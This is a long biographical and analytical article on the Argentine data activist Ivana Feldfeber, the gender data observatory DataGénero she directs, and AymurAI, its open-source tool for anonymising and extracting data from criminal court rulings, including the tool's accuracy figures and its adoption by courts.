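# Ivana Feldfeber: career and work as co-founder and director of DataGénero

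## From teaching to data work, up to 2020

Ivana Feldfeber is an Argentine educator and data activist who lives in Bariloche, Patagonia. She co-founded and directs DataGénero, a non-profit that describes itself as Latin America's first gender data observatory. According to DataGénero's *About us*, the observatory monitors data practices that affect women and LGBTI+ people and advises the governments and organisations that work with data. It also developed AymurAI, open-source software that extracts data on gender-based violence from criminal court rulings.

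Feldfeber came to data and AI work from teaching in poor districts of Buenos Aires, and is neither an engineer nor a computer scientist. The Open Knowledge Foundation, which promotes open data, chose her as the fifteenth of more than 100 people to interview about the future of open knowledge. The foundation said it admired AymurAI for being simple, private by design and focused on a real problem.

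Most of what is known about Feldfeber's years before DataGénero comes from Feldfeber herself. The fullest account is an undated interview in *Pathways to Impact*, by Perry Hewitt of data.org, an organisation that supports the use of data for social purposes. A few short biographies add dates and job titles, but they are so similar that they probably share a source.

### Gender data and data feminism

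Gender data are data collected and broken down to show differences between women, men and people of other gender identities. For example, if the police record only the number of murder victims, nobody can work out how many women were killed by a partner. To find that out, someone has to consistently record each victim's gender and relationship to the killer.

DataGénero holds that such data are often missing in Latin America. *Ivana Feldfeber Kisilevsky*, a fellowship profile from Yunus & Youth, reports DataGénero's position that nobody can create gender programmes without first understanding gender issues through data. That claim may be too strong, since a city can open a shelter for abused women without knowing how many need one. But without data, the city will not know how many beds to provide or whether violence is falling.

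The wider idea behind this work is called data feminism, a term from the 2020 book *Data Feminism* by Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein. *Feminist Data Practices*, a 2021 interview with the two in the journal *Diseña*, describes it as a way of thinking about and acting on data and data science. Data feminism draws on intersectional feminism, which looks at how gender combines with race, class and other sources of inequality.

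Lesnichevsky Boronat (2021) sets out the reasoning in *Aportes feministas al futuro de la ciencia de datos*, a master's thesis at the University of Barcelona. Data are produced by people who have their own histories and work in particular institutions. These people decide what to record, how to classify it and what to leave out, which is why D'Ignazio says that data are never "raw". Organisations with the resources to collect and analyse data on a large scale therefore hold power over people who only supply data. Lesnichevsky Boronat argues that for women this results in biased data, missing data about them, and exclusion from producing knowledge. Data feminists ask who made a dataset and who is missing from it.

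Feldfeber was one of the translators of the book's Spanish edition, which appeared online and was launched in Buenos Aires on 25 April 2023, according to Agencia Presentes' *How to work with science and data from a feminist perspective* (2023). She told Hewitt that the translation was still under way, so they must have spoken before the launch.

Data feminism now has open opponents. Godoy's *“Feminismo de dados”, a nova obsessão da esquerda universitária* (2026), which the Brazilian newspaper *Gazeta do Povo* ran in June under the label "culture war", calls it the new obsession of the university left. *O que é feminismo de dados e seu impacto na IA*, an explainer by the same journalist two months later, presents it as a challenge to the supposed neutrality of algorithms that has begun to influence Brazilian law. Argentine feminists had come to the practical side of data feminism in a different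 way some years before the book came out, because they wanted the state to count dead women.

In 2015 a 14-year-old Argentine girl was killed by her partner. A group of women artists, academics and journalists called a protest under the slogan #NiUnaMenos, "not one less". It became one of the largest feminist demonstrations in the country's history and spread to other parts of Latin America, as Leslie, Briggs and colleagues (2022) recount in *Data Justice Stories*, a collection of case studies from the Alan Turing Institute. The movement asked for legal abortion, a bureau of lawyers for victims of gender violence, compulsory training on gender for all public servants, and a registry of femicides, meaning killings of women because they are women.

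That demand made missing data an issue in street protests. In 2016 the Ni Una Menos collective went further and made a national index of sexist violence from data that the public supplied, to produce information that did not yet exist. The index's coverage depended on whom the movement could reach, so it could hardly replace an official registry, but it gave campaigners some evidence to put before policymakers.

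### Teaching in the slums of Buenos Aires

Feldfeber's work on gender-based violence began in schools. She had enrolled in biology straight after high school, hoping to go into environmental studies and education. The programme prepared students more for research than for applied work, so she switched to education.

She earned a bachelor's in general education and a second degree that she described to Hewitt as "social work education". The biographies call it social pedagogy, a branch of education concerned with people in difficult social circumstances, often outside the ordinary classroom. Feldfeber did not tell Hewitt which universities awarded the degrees or when, and the biographies give only the subjects. She spoke warmly of teachers who stressed critical thinking and social justice.

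One of her early jobs was running workshops on gender-based violence for children and teenagers in schools in the Buenos Aires slums. She also won several scholarships for related research, and in 2015 she studied Argentina's transgender community. She gave Hewitt no title or findings for that study, but its subject is related to DataGénero's later campaign to end gender data that allow only two categories. Feldfeber considers Argentina a good place to ask for this because its gender identity laws are progressive.

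She says she learned from the scholarships that she preferred direct service to research, especially using technology to help people in the poor communities where she worked. It was the second time she had turned away from research, for much the same reason as the first.

Feldfeber came to technology through her job at a food bank, which offered an evening meal to people from the neighbourhood who had not eaten during the day. It had received a huge donation of computers, but the staff kept them locked in a room, unused, because everybody was afraid of breaking them. Feldfeber asked her boss for access and set up a computer room that anyone could use.

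Her pupils were the women who cooked and cleaned there. Most were grandmothers, many of them in their sixties. Housework and caring for others had cut their schooling short, and they were in a programme that taught them to read and write and took them through elementary school. Feldfeber taught them to organise photographs of their grandchildren, write a CV, use email and go online safely.

Feldfeber concluded from this that being able to use technology can change a person's life. The story is weak evidence for such a large claim, because it doesn't include how many women came, for how long, or whether any of them found other work with the new CV. It is better evidence that the neighbourhood needed more than the computers the donor had assumed it lacked. They were no use to anyone until a teacher came who knew the women and could start from what they wanted to do, which was to look at pictures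 of their grandchildren.

After that, in Feldfeber's words, "things escalated". She began showing other teachers how to use technology in their lessons, then learned programming and robotics so she could teach them in class. Data.org's profile, *Ivana Feldfeber*, dates her work as a programming and robotics instructor from 2017, which suggests that the food bank came earlier. She was still teaching both subjects to children and teenagers in 2021, according to her speaker biography for PyData, a data analysis conference, titled *Ivana Feldfeber*.

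### From programming lessons to data

By June 2019, Feldfeber was describing herself as an educator and an analyst of educational data in the slides for a symposium in Córdoba on the gender gap in computing education (Alonso Alemany, Echeveste and colleagues, *La brecha digital de género en distintos ambitos educativos*, 2019). Each of the five speakers covered a different educational setting. Feldfeber covered informal distance education, using the example of Mumuki, an open-source platform for learning programming that a group of university teachers had developed. Mumuki's stated aim is to make digital literacy more democratic.

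The other speakers described the gender gap in computing. Marcos Gómez, who taught programming in primary schools, reported that, without teaching, a gap between girls and boys already existed at age 10 or 11. Emilia Echeveste, a psychologist, cited a 2015 finding from the Sadosky Foundation that a third as many girls as boys in Argentina were interested in studying computing. According to the political scientist Soledad Salas, women in the province of Córdoba made up 15 per cent of those entering computing degrees, 23 per cent of staff in technology companies and about 6 per cent of founders.

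Feldfeber presented Mumuki's efforts against stereotypes and its project combining programming with comprehensive sex education, which Argentine law requires schools to provide. The project offered activities on all five themes in the official guidelines and tied them to programming concepts. It brought together the two subjects Feldfeber had taught until then, gender and computers. In her slides, she described the approach as new, since teachers had little material that combined programming and sex education. The slides included no classroom results, so it is hard to know how well the combination worked.

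According to the PyData biography, Feldfeber worked as a data scientist at "an online platform" and looked at its data from a social and educational point of view. The biography doesn't name the platform, but it was probably Mumuki, because the job title matches the one in the Córdoba slides and no other platform appears in the record of those years.

Feldfeber worked as a data scientist and was running an observatory before she held any qualification in the field. She took a postgraduate diploma in data science and machine learning at the University of Córdoba in Argentina, but had not finished it in October 2021, when PyData's biography of her appeared. The author's note to her article *La perspectiva de género en el mundo de los datos*, on the Inter-American Development Bank's blog, also lists the diploma as in progress. Later biographies, including the one on DataGénero's page about the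 AymurAI team, list it as complete.

### The missing engineering degree

Feldfeber told Hewitt that the obstacles in her career had more to do with her background in education than with being a woman in charge of an organisation. She codes a lot in her free time and is largely self-taught, but she has no master's degree or doctorate, and she feels judged for holding a bachelor's in education. Some people, she said, look at her and think, "Oh, what is she doing here?" She finds this frustrating because she thinks an engineering degree is not what matters most when the subject is social policy.

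She replies that someone from the social sector who already understands how society works, and how deep its problems go, can learn to program more easily than a programmer can gain that understanding. She says teaching also taught her to manage people in a healthier way, improvise in an emergency, and work out what the person in front of her is going through.

Feldfeber does not compare people who made the move in each direction. Her claim rests on experience, most obviously her own. An engineer could fairly object that building software a court can rely on is much harder than learning to analyse a spreadsheet. DataGénero's own practice supports this objection, since it brings in engineers, mathematicians and physicists when it builds tools, along with sociologists, lawyers and people from public policy.

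The argument is more convincing as a claim about who should be on the team. A team counting violence against women has to decide what counts as violence, which details to record and how much a victim can bear to have made public, and programming skill doesn't settle any of these questions. Feldfeber seems to hold roughly this view. She says that no single perspective is enough, and she suggests that some newcomers could audit the technology that companies and governments use, or record where they use it, instead of becoming developers.

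Feldfeber went to many conferences on data in Latin America and, according to PyData, realised that no one there was talking about gender bias, gender data or feminism. "No one" may be too sweeping, given that Ni Una Menos had published its index in 2016 and Feldfeber herself had sat on a panel about gender and computing in 2019. But that panel was about how few women study and work in computing, which is a different question from what data include or omit about women. A profession with equal numbers of men and women could still produce data that misrepresent women or leave them out.

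In 2020 Feldfeber and seven co-authors wrote a text about data, which Lesnichevsky Boronat cites as one of the sources for the statement that data science now affects products, state policy and even how people relate to one another. Two of the eight, listed as M. García and Y. Quiroga, are presumably Mailén García and Yasmín Quiroga, who would be Feldfeber's colleagues at DataGénero. The observatory started during the pandemic, entirely online.

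## Founding and building DataGénero, 2020 to 2023

### Founders and founding date

In 2020, Feldfeber and seven co-authors published *¿Por qué necesitamos datos con perspectiva de género?* ("Why do we need data with a gender perspective?") under the observatory's name, and Lesnichevsky Boronat lists DataGénero as the publisher. However, the Paris Peace Forum's *AymurAI* (2025), a project summary for that year's AI Action Summit, gives 2021 as DataGénero's founding year.

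The evidence for a 2020 founding is better. In March 2021, Bercovich y Szulmajster, Feldfeber and colleagues (2021) were already reporting on their work with Criminal Court 10 in Buenos Aires, in *Datos con perspectiva de género y justicia abierta*. In a review of its year, DataGénero (2022) called the previous two years "very pandemic", which also points to 2020. The group may have worked informally at first and registered in 2021 as a civil association, an Argentine form of non-profit. That would explain both dates, but it is a guess. By late 2022, Feldfeber was signing as director of a civil association.

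PyData describes the observatory as Feldfeber's idea, which she carried out with scientists, activists and others from several disciplines and countries. Later biographies name two of these people as co-founders. Mailén García is a sociologist who had worked in municipal and provincial statistics, according to *Mailén García*, a note on the Inter-American Development Bank's blog. Yasmín Belén Quiroga is a lawyer and data analyst, and DataGénero lists her as secretary of Criminal Court 10. They brought experience of working in official statistics and in a court, which Feldfeber did not have.

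The biographies don't name the other founders. Sabina Bercovich and Martina Cantaro, who also signed the 2020 text, ran an early workshop for the observatory, so they may have been co-founders.

### What the observatory set out to do

Bercovich and Cantaro gave that workshop with R-Ladies, an international network for women and gender minorities who program in the statistical language R. *Desmitificando los datos*, the undated slides by Villafañe, Loto and colleagues, presents the choice of what to measure as a political decision. It lists violence, economic inequality, reproductive rights and the lives of trans people among the subjects on which Argentina lacks data.

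Participants in the workshop also made charts from figures on women in Argentine programming degrees between 2010 and 2015, which the organisation Chicas en Tecnología had compiled. Women made up about a quarter of the students, and their share was falling. The presenters then criticised the dataset. It recorded each student's sex without making clear whether that meant biological sex or the entry on an identity card, and it left out gender identity, so it couldn't be used to find out how many trans women were learning to program.

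The observatory's first projects included a manual of good practice, a study of data that should exist but don't, and analyses of data on menstrual health and on trafficking for sexual exploitation.

DataGénero's stated aims were to monitor data practices, give advice, and train the staff of governments, companies and other organisations. Its *What we offer* lists audits, training, talks and projects designed for each client. The group divided its work into "laboratories". According to DataGénero, the public policy laboratory tried to get state bodies to record more than two genders and to improve their administrative records, the files that offices create in their ordinary work. The data ethics laboratory asked what each dataset was for, because data can also be used to stigmatise or criminalise a group. DataGénero also says it wants to change the "extractivist and capitalist logics" of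 data production.

García knew some of the problems the observatory hoped to fix from her own job. In *Para hablar de la sociedad, los datos no bastan*, García (2021) recalls arguing with mathematicians at a statistics office who drew random samples of homes in tourist towns. They refused to allow for holiday homes because that would make the sample less random. Many of the homes they picked were empty, and they got angry when few people responded.

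García also points out that most national surveys by Argentina's statistics institute leave out slums and informal settlements, where the country's most vulnerable people live. Feldfeber had taught in such neighbourhoods. García is just as critical of researchers whose only evidence for a claim is "that's what you see in the neighbourhood". In her view, numbers show that a problem is collective, and interviews show what it is like to live with it.

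In *DataGénero*, a profile on the start-up platform VC4A, the observatory states that 90 per cent of the region's open data lacks a gender perspective and that more than half of companies working with technology and data have never had training in the subject. The profile mentions surveys but gives no sample, method or test for what counts as a gender perspective, so these figures are of little use as evidence. Its description of government data portals is more informative. According to the profile, the portals have no sections on gender, publish figures for two genders at most, and seldom let a reader follow a problem by area or over time.

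### The claim to be first

Nearly every biography of Feldfeber calls DataGénero the first gender data observatory in Latin America. In a post for the IDB blog, Feldfeber and García describe it a little more carefully as the first observatory "of these characteristics" in the region. Other organisations repeat the claim in much the same words, probably without checking it.

People in the region were collecting gender data before DataGénero. Ni Una Menos published its index in 2016, and the activist Helena Suárez Val had been recording femicides in Uruguay since 2015. Both were counting violence, while DataGénero meant to examine how institutions produce data of any kind. ODEGI, a feminist observatory of gender data and statistics that also offers training and works on public policy, is more similar to DataGénero. It gives no founding date, but its published charts cover work from 2020 to 2024,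 so it was active at about the same time. DataGénero may well have been the first organisation to do this combination of work. The broader claim that nobody in Latin America had an observatory for gender data before 2020 would need a survey of the region to support it, and nobody repeating the claim has cited one.

### Recommendations, manuals and a university course

The IDB post is a short guide for people who work with data. Feldfeber and García recommend thinking about gender from planning a survey to publishing its results, and training staff continuously. They want every dataset to come with metadata, a record of who collected the data, how, when and why. They also advise readers to protect privacy, find out who paid for the data, and ask what the data are for.

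They give a course as an example of the last point. A teacher may not need to know each student's gender, and can instead ask which pronouns people prefer. That lets the teacher address everyone properly without holding personal information that serves no purpose.

The example works for one class. A university that wants to know whether women drop out of programming more often than men would have to record gender, and DataGénero's usual complaint is that too few institutions do. Because the purpose of the data differs in each case, asking what they are for is more useful than a rule about pronouns.

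In 2022 the University of Buenos Aires approved DataGénero's seminar on data and gender as a semester course in the political science degree, and the observatory put together a teaching team. The same year it worked with DipLab, in the Chamber of Deputies (the lower house of Argentina's Congress), and with the Buenos Aires city government. This work led to manuals of recommendations on using data and artificial intelligence with a gender perspective. DataGénero mentions the manuals in a single sentence and does not say whether any official changed a form or a database because of them.

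### Snow, buses and the gender of a journey

Feldfeber applied the recommendations to transport in an article for the journal of Argentina's transport safety board. *Why do we need gender-sensitive data and statistics in transportation?* (Feldfeber, 2022) starts from the data feminist idea that a gender perspective can come only from the people who plan, collect, analyse and publish data.

Her main example is snow clearing in Sweden, which she takes from Caroline Criado Perez's book *Invisible Women*. In 2011 Sweden began to check all its policies for their effects on women and men. One official joked that at least nobody would interfere with snow clearing, since it couldn't have anything to do with gender.

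Women and men travel differently. Feldfeber reports that women make up about 63 per cent of public transport users in the United States and two-thirds in France, and that men are more often the ones who drive. Women also do 75 per cent of the world's unpaid domestic work, which affects their journeys. A man typically travels to work and back by the same route, while a woman may take a child to school, go to work, drive an elderly relative to the doctor and then stop at the supermarket, a pattern transport researchers call trip chaining. Clearing snow from main roads first helps people who commute by car but leaves women with pushchairs to get through the snow on the pavement. The Swedish authorities changed their snow-clearing priorities to take account of walkways.

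The argument is persuasive, but the evidence for it is uneven. To show who makes more linked journeys, Feldfeber gives figures of 54 per cent for women with children under five and 19 per cent for men, but she doesn't make clear what the percentages compare. She doesn't report whether fewer people fell after the change in Sweden, or what it cost. The article was for an Argentine public body, but none of its travel figures come from Argentina. That may be an example of the missing data she complains about, though she doesn't say so.

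Her second case comes from *Data Feminism*. In Detroit, white drivers killed six Black children on one street corner in six months. Residents knew how dangerous the route was, but nobody kept detailed public records of the deaths. Gwendolyn Warren, a local organiser, led a group of young Black people who worked with white university geographers to collect the information. In 1971 they published a map with a black dot for each place where a child had died.

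Feldfeber warns against collecting as much data as possible. She writes that programmers get excited about very detailed data, but nobody can be certain who will eventually have access to them, and someone could use them to track, harass or hurt a person. She also notes that Argentine law protects personal data.

In her own field, a full record of trip chains would include where a woman works, which school her child attends and when she will be at each. A violent former partner could use that information, but a city deciding which pavements to clear needs only the number of people who walk on them.

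### Translating *Data Feminism*

The observatory's largest project outside the courts in these years was the Spanish edition of *Data Feminism*. The team found the book so useful that they wrote to D'Ignazio and Klein on Twitter and offered to translate it. Agencia Presentes reports that, after several attempts, the team got permission from the publisher, MIT Press, to translate part of the book and then all of it.

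In February 2022 D'Ignazio came to Buenos Aires and talked with DataGénero for more than four hours. The observatory says that meeting laid the groundwork for the translation, and it delivered the final version in September.

García coordinated the translation and edited it with Lucía Peyrano and Florencia Aguilar. Feldfeber translated it with Gina Ballaben and Sofía García, and a larger group, including Suárez Val, contributed.

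As a test, the team also ran the whole book through an AI translation system. García thought the result was a good start but could not replace the translators. The translation lost the structure of the argument and the political intent of the language. It also introduced sexist language in places, in a book about how technology treats men as the default. The system always used the masculine form for "the researcher", which can refer to anyone in English, and it translated "they", as a pronoun for a non-binary person, as *ellos*, the masculine plural. The team presumably ran the test before delivering the text in September 2022, so it is a poor guide to the much stronger systems that came later.

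The translators had to make some of the same choices. They used gender-neutral wording where they could, and usually chose feminine forms where Spanish had no neutral option. They kept the masculine in a few places to make a political point.

Terms for race were harder to translate. D'Ignazio and Klein write "Black people" and "people of color", and García felt that the second phrase was not common in Spanish. The team settled on "racialised identities". This suits Latin America, where racism also affects Indigenous people, but it is vaguer than "Black people", which García said the authors had chosen to emphasise a particular struggle.

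The team presented the free online edition at Casa Brandon in April 2023. Epifanio López (2023) reviewed both versions for a Spanish journal and lists the translation as *Feminismo de datos*, published by MIT Press.

### Support programmes and a change of titles

While the translation was under way, DataGénero took part in two programmes that help new social projects grow, one from Yunus & Youth, where Feldfeber was a fellow, and the other from the Watson Institute. DataGénero says both helped it advance its projects and plan its future, but gives no details. In the fellowship profile, Yunus & Youth mentions one plan, a school of gender data with courses for citizens, organisations and companies. In the observatory's record of those years, the university seminar came closest to such a school.

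The profile and the IDB post both give Feldfeber's title as general director, and the IDB post lists García as director of strategic planning. PyData called Feldfeber CEO in October 2021, probably as a translation of "general director". She was executive director by December 2022, when the transport article appeared. García was general director at the book launch four months later and still had that title when she published *Perspectiva de género en los sistemas estadísticos* (2026).

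The change therefore probably took place in 2022, although outdated biographies often stay online. It is unclear how much the two women's duties changed. Feldfeber later told the Open Knowledge Foundation that a board decides on every alliance and project, so neither director runs the observatory alone.

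## Work with criminal courts and the AymurAI software, 2021 to 2026

### Criminal Court 10 and the 2021 report

Feldfeber's best-known project grew out of Criminal Court 10's existing practice of publishing its decisions as open data. The court, whose judge is Pablo Casas, hears criminal cases and minor offences in the city of Buenos Aires. Its data set lists every decision since August 2016. In June 2020, to coincide with Ni Una Menos, the court published a unified version with a gender perspective.

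This is an example of open justice, in which courts publish their rulings and statistics in a form that the public can examine and reuse. Its supporters hope it will increase trust in the courts. Bercovich y Szulmajster and colleagues cite a 2018 survey in which 24 per cent of Latin Americans trusted the judiciary, compared with 63 per cent who trusted the Church. They found no similar project in the region apart from one at another city court, number 13, which had copied Court 10's. A German site also published rulings, but sorted them by date rather than putting them in a table, so anyone analysing them had to collect and clean the data first.

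Their report was part of the Spotlight Initiative, a programme of the European Union and the United Nations against violence towards women. Sabina Bercovich, the consultant, wrote it with Feldfeber, García and Quiroga. The team interviewed the court's staff at length and then trained them in two sessions. The first covered everyday sexism, gender-based violence and patriarchy through games and group work instead of a lecture. In that session, staff also examined Argentine rulings to see whether the judges had taken gender into account. The second mostly covered tools for processing and analysing data, so that staff could keep improving the data set.

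The rulings the authors criticise by name come from other courts. In a 2018 case from Mar del Plata, the judges found that a teenage girl who had died had consented to sex with a drug dealer. The authors argue that the judges failed to see how unequal the two were.

They praise Court 10's own data as well collected and well organised. A reader can look up the ages, education and nationality of victims and aggressors, how they knew each other, the type of violence and even the insults used. They are struck by how few complaints of sexual violence the data contain, and ask whether there is really so little of it or whether people still cannot speak about it. They give no count, but think the limits of the court's jurisdiction do not fully explain the low number.

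The praise is not independent, because Quiroga, the court's secretary, had already written about open justice with Casas in 2019. The paper also doesn't report checking the table against the original rulings, which would have been the obvious test of the table's quality.

### From a paper to a pilot

To keep such a table up to date, somebody has to read every ruling, copy out the details and remove anything that could identify the people involved. In 2022 Feldfeber, Quiroga, Clarissa Guevara and Marianela Ciolfi Felice proposed a program to help with this in the paper *Feminisms in Artificial Intelligence*. According to the abstract on DataGénero's site, they planned a semi-automated prototype for court officials in Argentina and Mexico. The plan for Mexico seems to have been dropped, since no later list of users includes a Mexican court.

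The money came from Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) through the A+ Alliance, a coalition of technologists, activists and academics founded in 2019. The alliance's Feminist AI Research Network funded projects in three six-month stages, as Estrada, Sanabria and colleagues describe in *Challenges and results of aiding in the construction of a Feminist AI*. A team first wrote a paper, then built a prototype with the people who would use it, and finally ran a pilot with a public or private partner. The Costa Rica Institute of Technology managed the funds, paying half at the start of a project and half once the team had delivered.

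AymurAI was the network's first pilot. A+ Alliance's *Aymur AI*, written before June 2024, reports that the software was running in Criminal Court 10 and that the team wanted to recruit more Argentine courts and find partners in other Spanish-speaking countries. The team also planned to observe and interview staff in Courts 10 and 14 to find out whether the tool changed how they dealt with open data.

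Work on AymurAI probably began in March 2022, the date DataGénero gives. *Latin American women drive change in AI algorithms* (2025), an article by the science news site SciDev.Net, dates the software's introduction to 2021. However, the March 2021 report on the court doesn't mention the software, and the paper proposing to build it came out in 2022. The earlier date may refer to the start of the work with the court, or to DataGénero's disputed founding date.

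A SciDev.Net article lists IDRC and the Patrick McGovern Foundation among AymurAI's funders. IDRC also sponsored the article, so the favourable coverage of the project is not entirely impartial.

### Who did what

The A+ Alliance lists Feldfeber, Quiroga and Ciolfi Felice as the team. Quiroga knew the court's daily work firsthand. Ciolfi Felice trained as a systems engineer in Argentina, earned a doctorate in computer science in France, and is now an assistant professor of interaction design at KTH, a technical university in Stockholm.

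Collective.ai, an organisation that builds deep learning systems, developed the model that extracts data from rulings, according to DataGénero's technical description. Eight people labelled the training documents by hand. DataGénero also thanks software cooperatives but doesn't name them.

Feldfeber directed the organisation behind the project, co-wrote the court report and both research papers, and has presented the tool in public. No source credits her with a particular piece of the software. She can code and may have written some of it, but it is safer to call her AymurAI's co-creator and director than its developer.

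### How the software handles a ruling

AymurAI can anonymise a ruling and turn it into a row in a data set, and staff can use either function on its own. The steps below come from the *Manual de uso AymurAI* (2026) by the Consejo de la Magistratura de la CABA, the council that administers the city's courts.

To anonymise a ruling, a member of staff opens AymurAI, connects to the judiciary's server and loads the text as a Word file. The program looks for "entities", such as names or addresses, and proposes a label to replace each one. The user chooses which kinds of entity to hide and then reads through the text. The user can delete or change a wrong label, either in one place or everywhere it occurs, and can select and label any words the program missed. After this review, the user tells the program to anonymise the document and downloads the result.

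To build the data set, the user loads a ruling in the same way. The text appears on one side of the screen and a form on the other. The program uses light blue to highlight the details it has found, and the user clicks on one to put it into the form or types in something else. When the user confirms the form, the program adds a row to the table.

The manual ends with the download, so publishing the result seems to be a separate step. A page by A+ Alliance gives an illustrative scenario in which a court employee called Yasmín checks the previous day's rulings in the morning, replacing the address of a crime scene with an address tag, for instance, and the public database updates itself within minutes. The same page also states as fact that all criminal courts in the city publish their rulings this way. According to the alliance's other page, however, AymurAI is running in Court 10 and the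 team is still trying to persuade other courts to join, so the claim about all courts probably describes what the designers hoped for.

The software finds entities using a technique called named-entity recognition. The data-extraction model starts from BETO, a Spanish version of Google's language model BERT, which turns each word into a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words. A second network reads the sentence in both directions, and a final layer picks the sequence of labels that fits best as a whole. According to a catalogue entry by IRCAI and UNESCO, the software also uses regular expressions. These fixed search patterns suit text that always has the same form, such as a case number.

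DataGénero gives an example, with an invented defendant, of a sentence closing a case of minor injuries and threats. The model labelled the man's name as a name with a confidence of 0.65, and the words for "injuries" and "threats" as conduct at about 0.95.

### Missed names and false alarms

The program can mistakenly hide a harmless word or leave in a name it should have hidden. Hiding a harmless word makes the ruling a little harder to read, but the reviewer can see the unnecessary label and remove it. Missing a name is much worse, because a violent man's acquaintances or the victim's employer can learn who she is, and the court cannot call back copies that people have already downloaded. One missed mention is enough to identify her, even if the program has hidden her name everywhere else. This mistake is also harder for the reviewer to catch, because no label marks the missed name.

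The developers publish accuracy figures for the data-extraction model. Precision is the share of the model's labels that are right, and recall is the share of the real items it finds. The F1 score combines the two and is low if either is low.

| What the model looks for | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Aggressive phrases | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Relationship between accused and complainant | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
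| Place of the incident | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Form of the violence | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Gender-based violence | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Age at the time of the incident | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Average of all 24 labels | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The model is good at identifying details that look much the same in every ruling, such as names and dates, but weak at identifying gender-based violence, which is the project's main purpose. About half the passages it marked as gender-based violence were wrong, and it missed about two in five of the real ones. A data set built from unchecked labels would be close to useless for counting such violence. The reviewer therefore still has to do much of the work, and the program mainly saves copying.

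AymurAI uses a separate model to anonymise rulings, so these figures don't measure how well it does that. But they give an idea of the risk, because a program with a recall of 0.95 would miss two names in a ruling that mentioned names 40 times. The A+ Alliance claims "great accuracy" for Argentine criminal rulings but gives no numbers.

The model was trained on 1,200 rulings by one Argentine criminal court, and DataGénero warns that it may not work in countries with different legal systems or cultural norms. Offices in Chile and Costa Rica have since adopted it, so testing it there would be more useful than testing it again in Buenos Aires.

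### Local servers, open code and no large language model

Feldfeber told KTH that the team had made sure no data went to others, such as the cloud services of OpenAI, Meta or Amazon. KTH's *When data makes a difference* (2025) describes an application built so that sensitive data would never leave the building or be sent over the internet. This description matches the early version, which ran on a single computer.

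The arrangement in Buenos Aires has changed slightly. Consejo de la Magistratura de la CABA's *Manual de uso de AymurAI por servidores* (2025) already told staff to connect to a server with an address on the judiciary's domain, as the 2026 manual does. The text may therefore leave the building, but it stays on machines that the judiciary controls. This still keeps the rulings away from technology companies, which was the main aim. Staff also no longer need the old setup, for which AymurAI's code page told them to install Docker, a tool for running packaged software, and paste in a command.

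The team publishes the code, with its core under the permissive MIT licence, so any court can use it for free and any programmer can inspect it. The team keeps the training rulings private because they contain real people's details, and offers invented rulings that others can use to try the program or train a new model. This is a sensible compromise, but it means outsiders cannot repeat the developers' accuracy test. To find out how well the tool works, a court has to label some of its own rulings and compare those labels with the tool's output.

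As of May 2025, AymurAI did not use large language models like those behind ChatGPT. BETO is a small language model that labels text but doesn't write it. According to SciDev.Net, the team developed AymurAI before ChatGPT became popular, and the software sends exactly what it finds to the database. It can mislabel a phrase but cannot produce one that isn't in the ruling.

It is unclear whether this was still true in late 2026. The August 2026 manual doesn't name the model, but its steps are almost the same as a year earlier, which suggests that the technology hasn't changed much. Court 10 is less strict about newer tools. In December 2025 Casas showed the judiciary's AI committee Juzgado Abierto ("open court"), an "agent" separate from AymurAI that works with a database of all his decisions, and the committee discussed how to pay for AI licences so that other courts could have it, according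 to Consejo de la Magistratura de la CABA's *Acta de la reunión del 10 de diciembre de 2025* (2025).

The case for avoiding large models has also weakened, because a court can now run an open-weight language model on its own server, so privacy alone no longer rules one out. A small model is still cheaper to run and easier to check. DataGénero could test whether a larger one would do better on the labels on which AymurAI performs worst, which depend on understanding a whole passage.

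### "Doing the Feminist Work in AI"

In *Doing the Feminist Work in AI*, Ciolfi Felice and Feldfeber described how they made the software. The paper won a Best Paper award at CHI 2025, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. They used collaborative autoethnography, a method in which researchers study their own experience together. According to the abstract, they wanted to show the "feminist labor" behind the tool and offer an example to others who want to build AI differently.

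OwnYourAI, a company that sells AI services, gives a fuller account of the paper in its *Enterprise AI Analysis*, but this account warrants some caution. A court secretary told the researchers that, with AymurAI, "you don't have to make 750 million clicks", and the company turned this into a statistic of 750 million clicks saved every year.

In this summary, the difficulties were mostly practical. The courts had weak computers and no internet connection. The team had so few labelled rulings that it wrote a module to generate artificial examples. Team members disagreed about how much academic work should count as a contribution. They worried about taking money from large technology companies and felt they had to justify their methods more thoroughly than researchers in richer countries do.

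The team found that judges responded better to the promise of AI than to the promise of feminism, so it avoided making AymurAI look like a "feminist app". This probably helped the program get into courts that would have rejected a feminist project, but it also relied on the excitement about AI that Feldfeber criticises elsewhere. The team seems to have been aware of this, and it limited the program to anonymising and extracting data, with no part in judicial decisions.

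*Reimagining Data Work* (2026) describes another feminist project, whose organisers became more doubtful about building a tool at all. They set out to explore AI for dealing with media coverage of gender-related violence. During their workshops, sharing knowledge became a goal in its own right, and they ended up asking how to develop AI without assuming that it is inevitable. DataGénero had a stronger case for software because its task was narrower and a court wanted the result.

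Autoethnography is a good way to find out how a team worked and what it argued about, but it can't establish whether the software is accurate or saves time, because the authors are describing their own project. Feldfeber told KTH that the judiciary wants to use AymurAI and finds it easy to use, and the court secretary agreed. Interviews with staff in courts that didn't help make it would be better evidence.

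### Official approval and use

On 24 September 2025 Casas presented AymurAI to the city judiciary's AI committee. He stressed that it was free and open to audit, and that a person had to check the results. The 2026 manual dates the tool's official approval to this meeting, after a technical evaluation. The Consejo de la Magistratura de la CABA's *Acta de la reunión del 24 de septiembre de 2025* (2025) records the presentation but no approval. The committee may have left the decision out of its minutes. The evaluation matters more, because it came from outside the team, but the manual doesn't give its results.

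At the meeting, Juan Corvalán, representing the public prosecutor's office, questioned whether being free was so important. He said it mattered more for a system to be sustainable and to gain functions over time. He had just shown the committee a platform of his own, but his point is fair, since AymurAI depends on a small non-profit and its grants. The manual still lists DataGénero's email address and WhatsApp number for anyone with a problem.

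The lists of users differ:

- In May 2025, KTH reported that several criminal courts in Argentina and the prosecutor's office in Costa Rica were using AymurAI.
- In September 2025, Casas named the city's public guardianship office, the judiciaries of Chubut, Entre Ríos and Misiones provinces, and Chile.
- In November 2025, SciDev.Net reported use in courts in Argentina, Chile and Costa Rica, and data from more than 10,000 rulings.
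- In May 2026, the Civic Tech Field Guide, an online directory, listed Court 10, a federal court in Oberá, the public prosecutor's office, the judiciaries of Córdoba and Chubut, and Costa Rica's attorney general.

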